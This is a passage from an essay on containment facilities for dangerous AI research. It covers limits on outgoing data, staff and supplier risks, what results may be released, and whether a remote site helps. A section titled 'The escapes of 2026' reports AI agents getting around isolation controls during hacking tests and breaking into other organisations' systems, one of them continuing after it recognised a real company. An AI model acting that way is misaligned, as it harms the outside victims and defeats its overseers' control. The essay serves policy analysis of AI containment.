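| Actions of running models | Through a connection to other computers, or through staff who follow a model's advice | Physical separation, constant monitoring, quick ways to cut the power | Repair the damage, if it is limited |
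| Research ideas | In papers, conversations or finished products | Review before release, and separate teams that know only their own part | Very little |
| People's knowledge | When staff resign, defect or take another job | Background checks, contracts, good pay | Wait for the knowledge to go out of date |

MAGIC would use several of these barriers, and Miotti adds regular tests for weaknesses.

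The size of model weights makes them easier to guard. The published weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up about 700 gigabytes, while a 10,000-word report takes up well under a tenth of a megabyte. If a facility limited outgoing data to 100 megabytes a day, it could still send more than a thousand such reports daily, but the weights would take 19 years to send, or about five if compressed to a quarter of their size. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a pocket-sized drive, which can hold several such models, so the facility would also need to search people at the exits.

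A limit on data does not keep ideas inside. A better training method might fit on one page or in one researcher's memory. It could also do more harm than one stolen model, because anyone with enough chips could use it to build new models.

Suppliers are another weak point. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, Anthropic investigated a report in April 2026 that outsiders had used Mythos, a powerful model not released to the public, through a system meant for its contractors. The report concerned use of the model, not theft of its weights, but it suggests that a facility's rules have to cover everyone who can reach its models, whoever employs them.

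People are the hardest to contain, partly because they have rights. Technicians at the lunar laboratory had to sign an agreement that they would not try to break out of quarantine. They could accept this because the quarantine was meant to last only weeks, by which time any infection should have appeared. A few weeks of quarantine would not work for AI researchers, because they would still have their knowledge when they left. A facility could pay them to stay out of AI work for a year or two after leaving, and their knowledge would lose some of its value in that time, but no decent government could keep them on the site for life.

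### The escapes of 2026

Three companies disclosed in 2026 that AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. All three cases happened during tests of the models' hacking skills.

The most serious incident was at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and has since tightened its isolation, limits on internet access and control of model weights.

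The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, across three incidents, its models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

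A similar lapse at Google became public in September. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, mistaking them for authorised targets. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, that it did no damage, and that Google did not regard the incident as misalignment. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had been one of the few leading developers without such a lapse.

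OpenAI's models got through a barrier, while in Anthropic's case the barrier was missing. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair, though one of its models continued after recognising that it had reached a real company. The distinction matters less for containment, because an outside organisation suffers the same intrusion whether a model defeats the isolation or an engineer forgets to check it.

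Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a large developer can get through that many runs quickly, and a single mistake can affect many of them at once. The same testing contractor, Irregular, was involved in both the Anthropic and the Google cases. A shared facility would likewise concentrate the consequences of one bad setting, so inspectors should physically confirm that the network is disconnected before each dangerous experiment rather than rely on a contractor's description.

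None of these tests took place in anything like a sealed, jointly monitored site, so they do not prove that such a site would fail. They do show that even companies with excellent engineers and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment can assume isolation without checking it.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act.

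It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing, because the Act exempts research (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Stanciuc's article describes a possible way around the exemption, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. A treaty on isolated facilities would have to settle whether it covers research, because nearly everything done in them would be research.

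### What may come out

Antarctic cooperation depends on openness. Article III of the Antarctic Treaty provides for sharing results and exchanging scientists between stations. Such exchanges predate the treaty. In 1957 an American meteorologist spent the winter at the Soviet station Mirny while a Soviet colleague lived at an American base. A guest who stays all winter learns far more about a station than an inspector who comes for a day, so hosts with nothing to hide can gain trust with little effort.

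An AI facility could not offer the world the same reassurance, because its results might be dangerous. It could still be open with its member governments. Sealed checking machines can hide some secrets from inspectors, but resident reviewers who approve experiments will come to understand much of the research. If every member government receives the same results, inspectors have less to steal and the host has less reason to keep them out.

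Each additional member adds people who could leak dangerous material. If each member's staff had a 1 percent chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 5 percent with five members and about 25 percent with 29, the number of Antarctic Consultative Parties. Members could reduce this risk by letting only a few resident reviewers see the full methods and giving governments a summary of what the models can do. Governments that received only the summary would have to trust those reviewers, as most Antarctic states already trust other countries' inspection reports.

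Inspectors can check who and what left the building, and whether the model weights are still there, without learning why a training method works. Reviewers who judge whether an experiment is safe do need to know the method, so they should face the same restrictions on leaving as the researchers.

Deciding what to publish would cause constant arguments. In 2011 two research teams made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to publish their conclusions without the methods, then changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. Officials had found no workable way to give the details only to the scientists who needed them, which was part of the difficulty. The board was also judging finished work. An AI facility would do better to decide before an experiment which kinds of results it could release.

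Some results should be fairly easy to release, such as a test for dangerous abilities in a model or a fix for a weakness in ordinary software. A training method that makes models more capable should stay inside. The difficult cases are safety findings that could also help a careless developer. A technique for detecting deception, for instance, might show someone how to train a model that avoids detection. Such findings could go first to member governments and the developers who need the defence.

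The Apollo laboratory held everything until reviewers had cleared it, and an AI facility could do the same. The geologists hated this rule, and AI researchers would too. A deadline would help, after which a reviewer who still wanted to hold back a result would have to give the other members a reason. Without a deadline, a government could withhold a useful safety method because its own companies had not yet caught up.

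Facilities should confine dangerous material but disclose their failures quickly. NASA did not publicize most of the exposures in its laboratory, so outsiders could not judge how well the quarantine was working. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found all three of its incidents by the next day. Other developers could learn from both companies' mistakes without either company publishing its model weights. A facility could report when a breach happened, what escaped and how long it took to notice, but omit details that would help someone repeat the breach.

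### Would a remote site help?

The US Public Health Service wanted an "isolated forward receiving station" for lunar samples outside the country, but NASA persuaded it to accept Houston. Distance would have been useful against a disease, because a disease has to travel between hosts, which gives people some time to respond.

Distance does little to slow data transfer. An ordinary fast fibre connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry 700 gigabytes of model weights off the most remote island on Earth in less than ten minutes, and a satellite link of 100 megabits a second could do it in about 16 hours. Disconnecting a facility from outside networks is what protects the weights, and this is as possible in a city as on an island, though hidden transmitters may be easier to notice where there is little other radio traffic.

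A remote site makes people and objects easier to control. If everyone arrives by one boat, guards can search every bag. But staff have to leave sometimes. Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs, was on an isolated plateau in New Mexico, yet in 1945 Klaus Fuchs drove to Santa Fe to meet his Soviet courier. Staff also fall ill, and a remote facility would then have to choose, as NASA's planners did, between keeping someone in quarantine and getting them to a hospital.

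Power is the largest practical obstacle to an Antarctic site. A good diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so supplying 70 megawatts to 100,000 H100 chips would take about 420,000 litres a day, or about 150 million a year. All of it would have to come by ship. The United States ran a nuclear reactor at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972, but it produced less than 2 megawatts and proved unreliable. The site would also come under the Antarctic Treaty's rules on sharing results and admitting inspectors.

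Recruitment would also suffer. The best AI researchers can work almost anywhere for very high pay, and many would refuse to spend a year on an island with searches at the door. Those who did go might be unusually committed to the project, which could make them reluctant to stop it if they had to. Inspectors would be just as hard to attract. Repairs would take longer because every spare part would have to be checked on the way in and every broken one on the way out.

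Remoteness helps most in an emergency. A remote site with its own power station and no link to the grid would be easier to switch off without cutting power to a city, and fewer bystanders would be in danger if a government attacked it. A closed site beside a hydroelectric dam, with no data connection and one guarded road, would have most of the benefits of an island or a polar station, and its staff could still reach a hospital the same day.
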